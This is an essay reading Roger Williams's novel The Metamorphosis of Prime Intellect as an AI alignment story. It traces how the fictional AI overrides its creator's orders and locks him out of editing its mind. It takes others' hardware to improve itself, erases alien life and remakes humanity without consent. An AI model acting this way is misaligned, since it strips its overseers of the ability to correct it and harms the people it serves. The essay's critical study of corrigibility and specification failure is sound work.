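# The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect as an AI Alignment Story on LessWrong and r/rational

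## The novel and how it reached these readers

*The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* is a science-fiction novel that Roger Williams wrote in 1994 and published free online in 2002. It is about a computer, Prime Intellect, whose builder gave it the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's stories. The laws require a robot not to harm humans or let them come to harm, to obey humans unless that breaks the first law, and to protect itself unless that breaks either of the others. Prime Intellect gains control over matter and, acting on the First Law, abolishes death, illness and want for every human alive. Some of them hate it for that. The book has since become a reference point for people who argue about advanced AI, including readers of the forums LessWrong and r/rational. Their arguments often depend on details of the plot, some of them small.

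### The machine and its laws

Lawrence, a university researcher, has spent ten years on a series of conversational computers called Intellects. Each carries the Three Laws and learns by writing its own memory, a web of linked concepts that Lawrence calls the Global Association Table. He can inspect the table with the Debugger, but only by picking an entry and asking the machine what it means. Williams compares this to a neurosurgeon who stimulates one neuron and asks the patient what comes to mind. The Laws are embedded throughout the table, so a copy without them probably could not speak or reason, which Lawrence likes. He also keeps the source code secret, because the military is interested and he does not want his machines guiding missiles.

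Early on, the Laws seem to work. A reporter asks one of the smaller Intellects whom it would save if Lawrence were drowning half a mile from shore and a convicted murderer were drowning a quarter of a mile out. It answers that it would save the murderer because that rescue is more likely to succeed, though in a real case it would have to consider the danger he posed to other people. A moment earlier, Lawrence had been pleased to hear it work out on its own that the First Law protects everyone equally.

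The chip company ChipTec pays for Prime Intellect. Its engineers have found a way to send signals instantly over distances of up to six miles, the "Correlation Effect", and chips that use it let Lawrence link ten million processors. A month or so after Prime Intellect starts up, a gunman opens fire on Lawrence in a television studio, and from then on it refuses to appear on any screen he takes on stage. When Lawrence orders it to appear, it says it cannot because the First Law outranks the Second. He could probably find the link between live television and snipers in the table and delete it, but he is too proud of the machine's first independent act to try.

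The company wanted something it could sell, preferably to the military, and it now plans to shut down the project within two months. Prime Intellect has been working on the physics of the Correlation Effect at low priority, but it raises the priority now that Lawrence's job and its own existence are at stake. Lawrence gets hold of the company's classified test data, and in less than a minute Prime Intellect has a new theory of physics, under which its own chips can move matter. It lifts a briefcase, then sends a furious government adviser back across the company's grounds without asking him.

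Lawrence opens the Debugger and tries to add three rules:

1. Altering a human being without permission is a First Law violation of the second severity. Only directly causing a death ranks higher. The machine accepts this.
2. Interpreting the contents of a human mind in order to understand or predict behaviour is a violation of the same severity. The machine accepts this too.
3. Using any technology to manipulate a human's surroundings without permission is a violation of the same severity. The machine rejects this one, because it conflicts with a First Law duty already under way.

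There is a hospital less than two kilometres from the building, and Lawrence realises what the duty must be. His one remaining option is to go down to the basement and trip the circuit breakers, which he thinks would have a good chance of killing Prime Intellect. He knows this is the best thing to do, but he cannot make himself do it because he loves what he has made. In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, an essay he added to the novel's website, Williams criticises Lawrence for this failure and for several faults in the machine's design.

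### From one patient to everyone

The patient is Caroline Hubert, who is 106 and has cancer throughout her body. Her nurse has been stealing her morphine for years, so she lacks the tolerance her chart implies. A colleague who trusts the chart gives her too strong a dose, and her heart stops. Prime Intellect squeezes the heart by force, then drives its nerves with electrons, then removes the morphine from her body molecule by molecule. It then removes her tumours, all without anyone asking her. Lawrence's first new rule would seem to forbid the treatment, but Prime Intellect's duty not to let her die through inaction takes priority. This is presumably how Prime Intellect reasoned, though Williams never spells it out.

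Prime Intellect cannot watch over Caroline and study medicine at the same time. One of its programs, which exists only to propose new associations, suggests that control over matter would let Prime Intellect improve itself and so serve the Three Laws better. Prime Intellect then turns discarded silicon crystals into processors. The first block is about a metre long, takes about fifteen minutes to make, and has nearly ten times the power of the original machine. With the extra capacity, Prime Intellect reads a medical encyclopaedia directly from the hospital's discs and learns that Caroline is simply old, and that the same thing will happen to every human being unless somebody stops it.

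A military official then calls in a nuclear strike on the site, but learns that Prime Intellect has already replaced every radioactive isotope on the planet with something harmless. It has even adjusted the buoyancy of nuclear submarines to allow for the lighter material. Characters in the book call these events the Night of Miracles. That night Prime Intellect also shuts Lawrence out of the Debugger. He can still look at its mind but can no longer edit it, so the two rules he managed to add are among the last changes he ever makes.

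Then, in the Change, Prime Intellect rebuilds the universe as a simulated world, which its inhabitants call Cyberspace, and makes every human in it immortal. According to the novel's entry on TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, its motive is to keep anyone from coming to harm. This agrees with Lawrence's account in the novel that the First Law forced the Change just as it had forced the rescue of Caroline.

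### Life without death or want

Williams sets his opening chapter almost six centuries after the Change, so readers see the outcome before its cause. Fourteen trillion people live in Cyberspace. Prime Intellect will grant nearly any wish, as long as it does not affect another person without their consent. People choose their age, sex and species, and each can have a planet. After the Change, many people demanded that former murderers and rapists be punished, but Prime Intellect refused because they could no longer hurt anyone.

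Caroline is now 690. She lets her body age to its late thirties, then has it reset to about sixteen. She lives in an empty white space and asks for as little as she can. She sees being champion of the Death Jockeys, people who compete at dying in inventive ways, as her only distinction. The sport is made possible by the Death Contract, in which Caroline tells Prime Intellect to leave her alone for a fixed period, say twelve hours. Prime Intellect then cuts off contact, so she cannot call for help when the pain starts. At the instant of death, the First Law overrides the contract and Prime Intellect fully restores her.

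Prime Intellect once nearly failed to restore Caroline, who had arranged to catch rabies from a dog. The disease damaged her brain so badly that Prime Intellect could not build a coherent memory of her last hours. She did not exist for fifty-six hours, until it rebuilt her from scraps of temporary data already marked for erasure. It then banned further experiments of that kind. AnneMarie, the nurse who had stolen the morphine, came out of another contract, one with no time limit, insane. She joined the people who have Prime Intellect stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains and never do anything else. Contracts have had time limits ever since.

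At an annual party for people who committed murder before the Change, a guest tells Caroline that Prime Intellect wiped out the aliens. She thinks he is a lunatic, but eventually asks Prime Intellect about it. It tells her that, on a loose definition of life, there were 14,623 living planets besides Earth. Of these, 3,981 had organisms weighing a kilogram or more, and 429 had organisms complex enough "to be in danger of learning to use technology". Prime Intellect overwrote all of this life and kept static copies, complete records of organisms that no longer grow or reproduce. It did so to save resources, and because of a faint chance that one of the species might someday become a threat. It did the same to Earth's animals. The dog that gave Caroline rabies was a stored copy switched back on.

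Lawrence later explains that he had defined "human" in a way that left out animals and aliens. Under the First Law, their loss therefore had no weight against any danger they posed to people, so even a very small risk was enough to justify it.

### How Caroline and Lawrence bring it down

Caroline goes to find Lawrence, who lives alone on a small artificial planet behind a survival test meant to keep visitors away. The test takes her about nine months, most of which she spends in a boat she welded herself. She has come to accuse him, believing he controls the godlike Prime Intellect, but she finds a tired man with no control over it. He has tried and failed to persuade it to revive the aliens, and he cannot remove the Laws. He does not know whether it is stable, because it rewrote its own code at the Change and will not show him the result.

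He does have gauges. For each Law, Prime Intellect computes what Lawrence calls an Action Potential, a ratio:

*Action Potential = impact under the Law of acting ÷ impact under the Law of not acting*

Prime Intellect holds back until the ratio falls below one, when it has to act. The disaster with AnneMarie had pushed the ratio for the Death Contract from 1.12 to 0.99, and the time limit brought it back up to 1.06. The ratio for reversing the Change has been falling for 590 years and stands at 4.6 when Caroline first sees it. The loss of AnneMarie alone took it from 37 to a little over 12.

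It falls because Prime Intellect has no fixed test of who is human. As Lawrence reconstructs it, a human is something that began in a human body and still has desires for Prime Intellect to satisfy. Caroline objects that this is circular, because the Laws set out what to do for humans, and humans are defined as those the Laws apply to. Meanwhile, people have turned themselves into animals or given up their bodies. As they become stranger, the deleted aliens look more human by comparison, and Prime Intellect has more reason to suspect that some of the people it saved are, in effect, dead.

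Caroline takes the opportunity to talk to the machine directly. The figure drops to 3.8 when she says that she has not considered herself human since the Change, and to 3.2 when she says it is too late for people like AnneMarie. She argues that direct stimulation is a trap that nobody leaves and that the Second Law obliges Prime Intellect to help people into it, which lowers the figure to 2.8. It falls to 1.4 when she says that everyone will fall into the trap given unlimited time, and to 1.12 when she says that the Change will then cause far more death than it prevented. Lawrence has spent centuries trying to prevent this. He weeps, thinks it over, and says that he agrees with her, and the figure drops to 1.002. Then he orders Prime Intellect to begin stimulating the pleasure centre of his own brain, and it drops to 0.999.

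Lawrence had warned her that Prime Intellect no longer had the resources to undo the Change. If he is right, they have crashed it by giving it a duty that it must carry out but cannot. The simulated world disintegrates around them.

Lawrence and Caroline wake up as adolescents on an Earth with birds, rabbits and wolves but no other people. Little is left of civilisation except worked stone and holes where the basements were. Lawrence decides that the place is real after studying the shadow of a leaf, which shows a fine band of diffracted light that Prime Intellect's simulations left out unless someone asked for it. He concludes that they are mortal and that he has killed everybody else, but Caroline is delighted. They cross the continent to Arkansas and found a small community, where Caroline keeps as much technology from their children as she can, even the bow and arrow. Lawrence dies 42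 years after the collapse. Thirty-one years later, Caroline is dying too, and she tells her eldest daughter that the lost paradise was boring and that neither pain nor accomplishment mattered there.

It is unclear whether the two of them really escaped. In *So what happend to the Transmigration?*, a note about an unfinished sequel, Williams starts by assuming that everybody wakes up in Cyberspace after the last chapter, though he adds that it will not be quite that simple. His essay on the Singularity raises the same possibility. On that reading, Prime Intellect also made the empty Earth for them.

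### Violence, sex and the warnings

Williams put an accurate warning on the novel's home page about strong language and extreme depictions of sex and violence. An earlier, blunter version told anyone under 21 or easily offended to leave. In the first chapter alone, Caroline consents to sexual torture by Fred, a man who killed two children before the Change, and then to being skinned alive in a staged concentration camp. In the last chapter, Lawrence sexually abuses their twelve-year-old daughter, after years of resisting Caroline's insistence that their descendants start breeding as early as possible. Williams describes the abuse explicitly.

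The torture serves the plot, since the Death Contract is the clearest case of people using Prime Intellect's help to get what it exists to prevent. The incest is harder to explain this way. Caroline's argument about a limited gene pool follows from the ending, but the story of the machine doesn't depend on it.

### Publication and first readers

The novel first appeared on Kuro5hin, a discussion site where Williams published essays and stories from 2001 to 2007 under the name localroger. The site's founder, Rusty Foster, hosted it. Sources differ slightly on the date. The author's copyright notice on the novel's pages, which is the better evidence, gives 1994 and 2002, while the publisher's blurb reproduced by BookOwl, a book catalogue, dates the free release to January 2003.

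Slashdot, then one of the main news sites for programmers, brought the novel to a wider public in February 2003 with a review also titled *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*. The reviewer, loucura!, gave the novel eight out of ten and passed on the stern early warning. The review's URL dates it to 10 February, but Know Your Meme's *The Metamorphosis of the Prime Intellect* dates it to 21 February.

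Williams recalls that he was still getting hundreds of e-mails about the book a few months after it went online. In April 2003 he estimated that it had between 5,000 and 10,000 readers. According to the blurb for the print edition, self-published through Lulu the same year, the novel had been downloaded more than 10,000 times. That is compatible with his estimate, since many people download a free novel and never finish it. These numbers are small for a novel, but respectable for one without a publisher.

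According to Williams, Kuro5hin went offline permanently in 2016, and his other writing there was lost. The novel survived because he had moved it to his own site. It reached another audience in January 2022, when the YouTube channel Atun-Shei Films posted an analysis of it.

### LessWrong and r/rational

LessWrong is a forum that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for people who want to reason better. Its members write long posts and debate them in the comments. A large share of the posts now concern AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers actually want. Williams's essay shares some of the forum's vocabulary. It has a section headed "Fun Theory" and calls Prime Intellect a "Seed AI", meaning an AI that can improve itself until it far exceeds human intelligence.

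The novel comes up on LessWrong when someone asks for reading recommendations. In October 2021 a member asked for fiction about alignment, and one answer offered the book as the story of a "partially aligned AI" that takes over early. It came up again in January 2023, when someone asked about science fiction and transformative AI. "Partially aligned" is a fair description. Prime Intellect wants people to be safe and to have what they ask for, which is much of what Lawrence wanted from it. But it also destroys the life on more than fourteen thousand planets as a precaution, and then keeps Lawrence from correcting it.

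The Reddit forum r/rational is devoted to rational fiction, stories in which characters solve problems by reasoning and the world follows consistent rules. Yudkowsky's fan novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* is the best-known example of the genre.

Williams wrote his book well before the label "rational fiction" came into use, and it fits the definition unevenly. The rules of Prime Intellect's mind are explicit, down to three decimal places, and Caroline wins by exploiting the term in them that nobody has defined precisely. She also reasons carefully on her boat trip. She packs food for two years in case the planet is as large as Earth, then works out its real size from how much of a ship and a mesa she can still see at various distances. The physics is much looser. The Correlation Effect begins as a way of connecting chips, but by the end of the second chapter it ignores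 thermodynamics and can do more or less whatever the story needs. Lawrence reasons correctly about the circuit breakers, when reasoning would have mattered most, but he leaves them alone and goes for a walk on the grass.

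## The reading as a specification failure

One way to explain "partially aligned", a LessWrong member's description from 2021, is to read the novel as a story of specification failure, in which a system meets its stated goal but that goal is not what its makers wanted. This reading doesn't require Prime Intellect to be malicious or to malfunction. Prime Intellect is considerate throughout. When Mitchell, the adviser it sent across the company's grounds, tries to shoot Lawrence, it makes the gun vanish, apologises, and offers to return it if he promises not to use it. It follows its rules from the day it starts up, yet it produces a world that Lawrence, its maker, thinks is wrong and cannot repair.

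### What the Laws leave open

Williams has an earlier machine, Intellect 39, explain the Three Laws to a reporter. "No robot may harm a human being," it tells her, "or through inaction allow a human being to come to harm." The Second Law requires it to obey people unless it is "told to harm another human". The Third Law requires it to keep itself "ready for action" and protect its existence, unless that conflicts with the other two.

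Read literally, this Second Law lets a robot refuse an order only when the order would hurt someone else. When Lawrence ordered Prime Intellect to appear on stage with him, the order put Lawrence himself at risk. Prime Intellect refused because the First Law also requires it to prevent harm, a duty that drives most of the plot.

The Laws also depend on words that the machine has to work out for itself. In chapter seven of Williams's novel, Lawrence tells Caroline that Prime Intellect obsesses over the Laws, which contain ideas such as "human", "harm" and "command", and can never be sure it fully understands them.

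In the hospital, Prime Intellect judges harm by what it can measure, such as a pulse, nerve signals and cells that a healthier woman lacks. It doesn't measure pain, so when it strips the morphine from Caroline's body, it brings back the pain that the overdose had just relieved without knowing that it has done so. After reading the medical encyclopaedia, it counts old age as harm, and soon the mere existence of nuclear weapons is enough for it to act. Williams writes on the novel's home page that Lawrence "had not realized how much harm his super-intelligent creation could perceive".

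After the Change, Prime Intellect counts far fewer things as harm. Lawrence says that little affects the First Law any more. Prime Intellect can undo almost any injury, so an injury hardly counts, and a death counts only until it restores the person. It therefore refuses to punish murderers, on the ground that they can no longer hurt anyone, even while one of them tortures Caroline at her request. Lawrence presumably wanted neither this very narrow definition of harm nor the very broad one that came before it.

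The definition of "human" also causes trouble from the start. Prime Intellect finds people in its scans by signs such as body temperature and electrical fields. Caroline, who weighs forty kilograms and is close to death, shows almost none of these signs, so it takes several moments to recognise her as a person. Later it comes to see humans as creatures driven by built-in needs, much as the Laws drive it, and thinks it differs from them in species rather than genus. By that standard, an alien that feels hunger should also count as human. But Lawrence's original definition excludes aliens, so they lose their worlds.

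The rule on inaction leads Prime Intellect to act on these judgements by creating a new universe. Intellect 39 tells the reporter that it cannot break the First Law "within the limits of our capabilities", which means that the duty grows with the machine's power. The duty is small for Intellect 39, which hangs in a metal cage and can do little except talk. A bystander who cannot cure cancer does nothing wrong when a stranger dies of it, but once Prime Intellect can cure everybody, it has allowed every death that it fails to prevent, and the First Law sets no point at which it has done enough.

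The Law therefore also gives Prime Intellect a reason to seek more power, and nothing in its programming prevents this. It builds its first new processors from silicon crystals that belong to ChipTec. It never occurs to Prime Intellect that the crystals are not part of "its" project, because they are in "its" building. Williams adds that Lawrence would probably have installed the extra processors himself if ChipTec had supplied them, and that this is the only reason Prime Intellect can do it.

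Lawrence's later rules have the same weakness as the original Laws. A rule typed into the Debugger gets its meaning only from other entries in the machine's memory, and that meaning does not always match what he intends. To protect people's privacy, he forbids Prime Intellect to interpret the contents of their minds. But a person can still tell it to stimulate a particular neuron, since that is a physical act specified from outside, and people find their own pleasure centres this way. Prime Intellect also does not count hormones and neurotransmitters as part of thought, and in the opening chapter Fred uses them to fill Caroline with terror and craving. The ban may also have deprived the machine of its best evidence about whether people were happy.

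### The "Second Law lock-out"

In his essay on the Singularity, Williams mentions the novel's "Second Law lock-out situation" once without defining it, but the plot suggests a meaning. Humans ordinarily use the Second Law to tell Prime Intellect to do something differently. Intellect 39 assures the reporter that it would turn itself off if someone with the authority told it to, and that its owner's wishes would take precedence over hers. It is promising corrigibility, the willingness of a system to let its makers correct it or shut it down.

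The promise holds only while nobody's life depends on the machine. When Prime Intellect is keeping Caroline's heart going, shutting down would let her die, so the First Law would override an order to shut down. Once it learns about ageing, there is always someone who would die if it shut down.

The same obstacle prevents repairs. Lawrence has argued for centuries that Prime Intellect should restart the alien worlds. He can order it to, but orders fall under the Second Law, and he wants to correct how the machine applies the First. He once tricked it into displaying the Action Potential for showing him the code it rewrote at the Change. The figure was 1.065, which means it rates showing him the code as about 6.5 per cent worse than withholding it, and that small difference is enough for it to refuse.

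The phrase more likely refers to the lock-out from the Debugger, because Williams says later in the essay that Lawrence's main failure was making a machine that keeps him from repairing its faults. It could also refer to the crash, since Lawrence says that in the original design a paradox would first have brought down the program that handles the Second Law.

### Williams's diagnosis

Williams reports that Prime Intellect is "under-engineered" by the standards of the people then writing about the Singularity, above all because the Three Laws do not separate short-term goals, which belong to a particular project, from "supergoals", which define a system's reason for existing. Keeping Caroline's heart beating is a short-term goal. A supergoal would cover whatever makes it worth keeping her alive, and a machine that had both could notice when the short-term goal no longer served the supergoal.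 In the novel, Lawrence describes the Laws both as reflexes that Prime Intellect cannot help acting on and as its reason for existence, so rules suited to single tasks also serve as its purpose.

Williams also says that the machine has no ethical system of its own and that its goals concern people's immediate desires. He thinks this might be enough for a box built to pass the Turing test, but not for something with godlike power. His point helps explain life after the Change, because once nobody can die, Prime Intellect has little to guide it except what each person asks for next.

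Williams is just as hard on Lawrence, who doesn't seem to have much of an ethical system either. He thinks Lawrence is especially culpable because the design would have let him install a sturdier one in the machine. Lawrence also lets Prime Intellect go when he might have stopped it. In the seventh chapter he tells Caroline that he would have pulled the plug if he had suspected how much power it would gain. She says "Bullshit", and the second chapter supports her. There, he works out what is happening while the circuit breakers still give him a good chance of stopping it. The first block of new processors takes about twenty minutes to fill and test, so he may have had about that long to act.

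Williams doubts, however, that anyone could build the machine he is criticising. In *Technical Background*, his notes on the novel's science, he expects that the makers of such a machine will have to educate it through something like a human childhood, and that they will discover techniques that work more than they will design a mind. He does not see how they could even begin to implement the Three Laws until the technology is quite mature, and he doubts that they would understand the machine well enough to add gauges like Lawrence's. He says the development of AI in the story is not very realistic, though the plot needs it.

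In the Singularity essay, Williams predicts that early systems will probably lack even Lawrence's inadequate version of the Laws, because their makers will care mostly about getting them to work. He isn't much bothered by a mechanical dog without a thought-out ethical system, but he worries more about the same kind of system driving a car, and still more about it becoming a seed AI. He hopes the simple systems will come first and give people time to prepare.

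These views are in tension with his diagnosis, because if nobody can write a machine's goals directly, nobody can simply add the missing supergoals. The diagnosis works for Prime Intellect because Lawrence can grade violations of the First Law by severity at a keyboard.

### The Friendly AI comparison

Williams names none of the theorists he has in mind, but he accuses Lawrence in one of his headings of getting "Friendliness" wrong, and that was Yudkowsky's term. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by systems capable of making real-world plans. That phrase could pass for a summary of the First Law, but the two differ when the definition is wrong. Yudkowsky wanted a Friendly AI to be sensitive to its programmers' intent, including their intentions about which intentions matter. Ideally, it would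 still act well even if every programmer had misunderstood what acting well meant. Prime Intellect instead keeps Lawrence's definition of "human" even when Lawrence objects to it.

Yudkowsky also gave the example of a perfect AI, which should act well whether it runs a city's traffic or serves as the "operating system" for all the matter in a solar system. Intellect 39 talks to reporters well, and Lawrence takes its success at this small job as evidence about a far larger one. Prime Intellect's own record is hardly longer, since it has run for about a month and its First Law has overridden an order once.

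Yudkowsky often summarised his aim as, in part, "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", though he meant that for human readers and not as an instruction to a machine. Prime Intellect does very well on involuntary death but badly on coercion, since it puts everyone through the Change without asking and offers no way out. Yudkowsky also asked whether a doctor is unfriendly if he gives a lethal injection to a terminally ill patient who has explicitly asked to die. Prime Intellect could never do what that doctor does, and it will restore Caroline every time, however often she asks to die.

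Yudkowsky was less gloomy about wishes than the novel is. He thought that most scenarios in which an AI exploits loopholes in its rules, as the devil does in stories about contracts, project human motives onto machines. The novel supports this view, since the loophole-seekers in it are mostly human. He also discussed an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, and turns the solar system into computing hardware. He argued that the story alarms people because they can all tell that this is unfriendly. If an AI fully understood how people make that judgement, its designers might not need to compromise.

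Prime Intellect suggests how that hope could fail. It has heard Lawrence's argument about the aliens many times and is clever enough to follow it, but understanding what its maker wants does not help unless it is also built to act on that understanding.

Yudkowsky's 2007 LessWrong essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes a device that can bring about any outcome you specify but understands nothing. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, so you ask for her to be far from its centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. Your wish left out almost everything you cared about, and Yudkowsky concludes that a wish-granter is safe only if it shares your whole standard of judgement. Prime Intellect understands more than this device, since it knows that Caroline should be alive at the end. But "keep people from harm" is also an incomplete wish, and Lawrence is still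 adding conditions to it when Prime Intellect stops accepting them.

### An illustration with numbers

Some of the trouble seems to come from ranking the Laws so strictly. The following illustration uses invented numbers. Prime Intellect can grant wishes worth 100 units at a 1 in 1,000 risk of a permanent death, or it can refuse, which carries no risk and grants nothing. If safety ranks strictly above wishes, it always refuses, however large the wish and however small the risk. If it adds everything up instead, it has to put a price on a death:

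*value of granting = 100 − (0.001 × cost of a death)*

| Cost of a death | Expected cost of the risk | Value of granting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 units | 10 | 90 | Grant |
| 100,000 units | 100 | 0 | Indifferent |
| 1,000,000 units | 1,000 | −900 | Refuse |

Under a strict ranking that puts preventing death first, no lower-ranked benefit can justify even a small risk of death. Prime Intellect's ban on deaths like Caroline's from rabies fits this pattern, since Williams has it tell her that there was only "a small possibility" of failing to bring her back.

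A weighted sum would not have saved the world of the novel, though, because what Prime Intellect leaves out matters more here than how it combines the rest. The aliens would still have counted for nothing, so Prime Intellect would have deleted them either way. A weighted sum would also have counted the abolition of death as an enormous gain, unless Lawrence had assigned a large penalty to remaking people's lives without their permission.

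### Rules, interpretation or correction

Death Contracts count against the view that Prime Intellect applies its rules mechanically. A machine that applied the First Law that way would never let Fred near Caroline, but Prime Intellect negotiates terms with her and later adds time limits after a disaster. It also has to choose between conflicting orders when the person under contract changes her mind. She ordered it to leave her alone and now she wants help, and the wording of the Second Law does not settle which wish takes priority. Lawrence explains that the Action Potential around the contract then drops to about 1.06, and Prime Intellect narrowly sides with the earlier order.

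Prime Intellect interprets its Laws, and the specification reading has to account for that. The reading still holds because Prime Intellect's freedom to interpret them is limited. Intellect 39 tells the reporter that it would weigh every factor, always reach the same conclusion in the same situation, and be unable to go against it. Caroline can change Prime Intellect's view of who is human, but she cannot persuade it to ignore what follows from that view.

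Better rules would have prevented some of the damage. A wider definition of "human" might have saved the aliens. A rule that always put consent ahead of rescue would have prevented the Change, but it would also have left Caroline to die in the hospital, because her heart had stopped and she could not consent. An exception for emergencies would fix that case, but Prime Intellect could then conclude that old age is an emergency. Somebody has to foresee each of these cases, and Lawrence had not foreseen that his machine would touch the physical world so soon. The lack of corrigibility is therefore the more serious fault. Mistakes in the rules and in their interpretation were likely in any case, and the lock-out made them permanent. The only correction left to Lawrence was the crash, and in the last chapter he sobs that it erased about ten thousand years of civilisation.

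Yet Lawrence had wanted a machine that resisted interference. When a military official named Blake assumes that Lawrence can override the First Law, Lawrence answers that he would have to repeat ten years of work to do it. Blake complains that this could limit the software's uses, and Lawrence says "Good". A moment later he realises that Blake and Mitchell arranged the shooting in the television studio to test the First Law. If the machine had accepted correction from anyone in authority, these men would have been among the first to correct it. A corrigible machine would have needed a rule about whose corrections to accept, and that rule could also have been wrong.

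Prime Intellect would have needed correction even if its goals had been good. Williams compares the novel with his short story *Passages in the Void*, in which the machines are as helpful and friendly as anyone could wish, but the universe limits what they can know and control, and a mistake causes human extinction. He does not believe that even a machine on Prime Intellect's scale could avoid all mistakes. He wants the ethical systems of such machines to include rules for managing risk, because the possible damage from a mistake grows in proportion to the machine's power.

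## Whether the world after the Change is bad

Anyone who reads the novel as a warning has to think that Prime Intellect made the world worse, as Lawrence and Caroline do. But Prime Intellect saved every living person from dying, and some readers find its world attractive.

One complaint about the world after the Change is that nobody chose it and nobody can leave it, even through a Death Contract. Another is that achievement loses much of its point when anyone can have a planet by asking. A third is that Prime Intellect removed the life from more than fourteen thousand other worlds. A tagline for Williams's novel describes a future with no war, famine, crime or sickness, "and nothing to do".

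In its favor, the Change prevented billions of deaths. Roughly fifty million people died every year in the late 1980s, when the Change takes place. At that rate, about 30 billion would have died over the next 590 years. Caroline, who would have been among the first, is alive and fit at 690.

In the ending, fourteen trillion people lose all this because two of them agreed to it. If Lawrence is right that he has killed everybody else, he and Caroline have done something worse than what they blame Prime Intellect for. Prime Intellect moved about five billion people into a new world without asking them, but Lawrence and Caroline would have killed nearly three thousand times as many without asking. Their children don't choose the empty Earth either, and they grow up there without medicine. Lawrence also abuses his daughter, which Prime Intellect would have stopped.

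Williams tells the story mostly through a murderer who can no longer kill anyone, a programmer who can no longer fix his program, and a woman whose only distinction is her skill at dying. These are unusual reasons to be unhappy, so the characters may not be typical of the other fourteen trillion people.

### Whether an endless life can stay worthwhile

Williams thinks most people would end up dissatisfied. His reason, from his essay on the Singularity, is that fun and happiness are states, while life is a process. Solving a Rubik's Cube is a pleasure because finishing it changes you.

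Williams had seen card counters stop enjoying the game in casinos. Some of those he sat with at blackjack could follow a table full of cards without thinking, and they could barely contain their boredom while they won or lost tens of thousands of dollars an hour. They knew from their spreadsheets that, despite these swings, their winnings would reliably grow over time. Williams writes that the first million had been an adventure, but the second was "just a grind".

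He explains this by saying that people enjoy accomplishing things because that enjoyment leads them to survive and reproduce. He doesn't think this drive is suited to eternity, or to a machine that does everything on request. He still thinks people need such machines, because the same drive already leads them to overcrowd the Earth and pave over its forests.

One solution would be for the machines to rewire people to be happy in an unchanging existence. Williams doubts that these people would still be human, or even alive. He says the novel's wireheads, such as AnneMarie, no longer exist in any sense that matters, though they still take up memory.

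He suggests "managed un-growth" instead. Immortals who keep growing, whether by enlarging their minds or by having children, will eventually run out of room. The novel's own figures show how quickly this could happen. Williams effectively sets the Change in 1988, when the world had about 5.1 billion people. To reach fourteen trillion in 590 years, the population has to grow by only about 1.3 per cent a year, more slowly than it was actually growing then. Another 590 years at that rate would bring it to about 38 quadrillion.

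Death and decay now make room for new things. Williams thinks immortals might instead use gradual forgetting or a periodic reset like the one in the film *Vanilla Sky*. He expects people to dislike any method that works, but practically endless pleasure might require one.

The example of the card counters doesn't quite prove his point. Williams himself says that blackjack is simple enough to master completely, and a bored player can quit and learn something harder. The fact that such a game goes stale doesn't show that everything worth doing can be mastered completely.

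Yudkowsky was more hopeful. In his essays on fun theory, from late 2008 and early 2009, he argued that a very long future could stay good if someone designed it well. He agreed with Williams about a good deal. In *High Challenge* he compared life to a video game, which doesn't keep getting better as you make it easier, and he wanted to abolish drudgery but keep difficult work worth doing. In *Complex Novelty* he accepted that learning uses up fun, because you can't have the same insight twice. But he thought a more intelligent mind could understand so many more things that it would gain new fun faster than it used up the old, so the remedy for boredom was to become more intelligent at the right speed. Their main disagreement is over this remedy, which Williams finds "entirely unconvincing" as a source of fulfilment.

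Williams may be right in the very long run, if a finite universe allows only a limited number of different experiences. But exhausting them could take far longer than the 690 years Caroline has lived.

Some of Yudkowsky's other essays in the series could be about Prime Intellect, though he was discussing other things:

- In *Free to Optimize* he preferred a world with better rules, which people could understand and use to plan their own lives, to one with a god who answers prayers.
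- In *Amputation of Destiny* he complained that the superintelligent Minds in Iain Banks's Culture novels leave the human characters with little that matters to do.
- In *Devil's Offers* he doubted that it helps people to give them options that can destroy them in a moment of temptation.

Prime Intellect constantly grants people's wishes, and the Second Law requires it to give unlimited pleasure to anyone who asks. If Yudkowsky is right, much of Caroline's misery comes from a design fault, and a better design could keep people immortal without causing that misery.

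Caroline also uses that offer of pleasure against Prime Intellect, arguing that everyone will accept it sooner or later. She is right only if the risk of accepting doesn't fall too quickly over time. Suppose, to invent a number, that one in a hundred of the people still holding out accepts each century. If that risk never changes, about 6 per cent will have accepted after six centuries, 63 per cent after ten thousand years, and nearly everyone after a hundred thousand. But if the risk halves every century, perhaps because people get better at resisting, about 98 per cent will never accept. Even if the risk doesn't fall like this, a long waiting period, much like the time limits on Death Contracts, would be a milder remedy than ending the world.

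Fiction is not a very fair test of a utopia, because a story needs conflict and a good future should have less of it. In his 2009 essay *Serious Stories*, discussed in *How the Ethisizer Almost Broke Story*, Yudkowsky wrote that every utopia so far has been to some degree "a place where you wouldn't actually want to live". Karnofsky notes in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* that people now rarely describe possible utopias and pay much more attention to dystopias.

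In *Eutopia is Scary*, also from 2009, Yudkowsky argued that even a successful future would shock people from our time if they arrived without time to adapt. He pointed out that setting a cat on fire was popular entertainment in the sixteenth century, so tastes can change a lot. A reader's horror at the Death Jockeys is therefore weak evidence that their world is bad. Caroline's unhappiness is better evidence, since she has had almost six centuries to adapt.

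### Whether an unchosen good is a good

Williams offers another reading of the ending, in which Caroline and Lawrence wake up in Cyberspace in the "unwritten Chapter 9". In that case, he writes, all of chapter eight might be Prime Intellect working out how to keep people happy in the long term. Once Caroline and Lawrence think they are mortal, they find another day of life worth working for because they can't be sure of getting it. Prime Intellect would have learned that what people think they need is not always what they do need. Williams expects Caroline to be furious when she wakes up, and suggests that Prime Intellect might then make her forget in some controlled way.

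On this reading nobody has died, which removes the worst objection to the ending. But Prime Intellect has deceived two people for more than seventy years, for their own good and without their consent, and may later tamper with their memories. The reading also leaves unclear whether the children are real people. Either they are, and Prime Intellect has let one of them be abused, which is hard to reconcile with the First Law, or Caroline has spent her last decades raising imitations of children.

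Yudkowsky's short story "Failed Utopia #4-2", from January 2009, is about another machine that helps people without asking them. A married man wakes up to find that the machine has sent men and women to different planets and made an ideal new partner for each of them. He wants his wife back. The machine knows people would have wanted it programmed differently, but it doesn't care about anything missing from its maker's list of precautions. Lawrence gets much the same response from Prime Intellect when he argues for the aliens.

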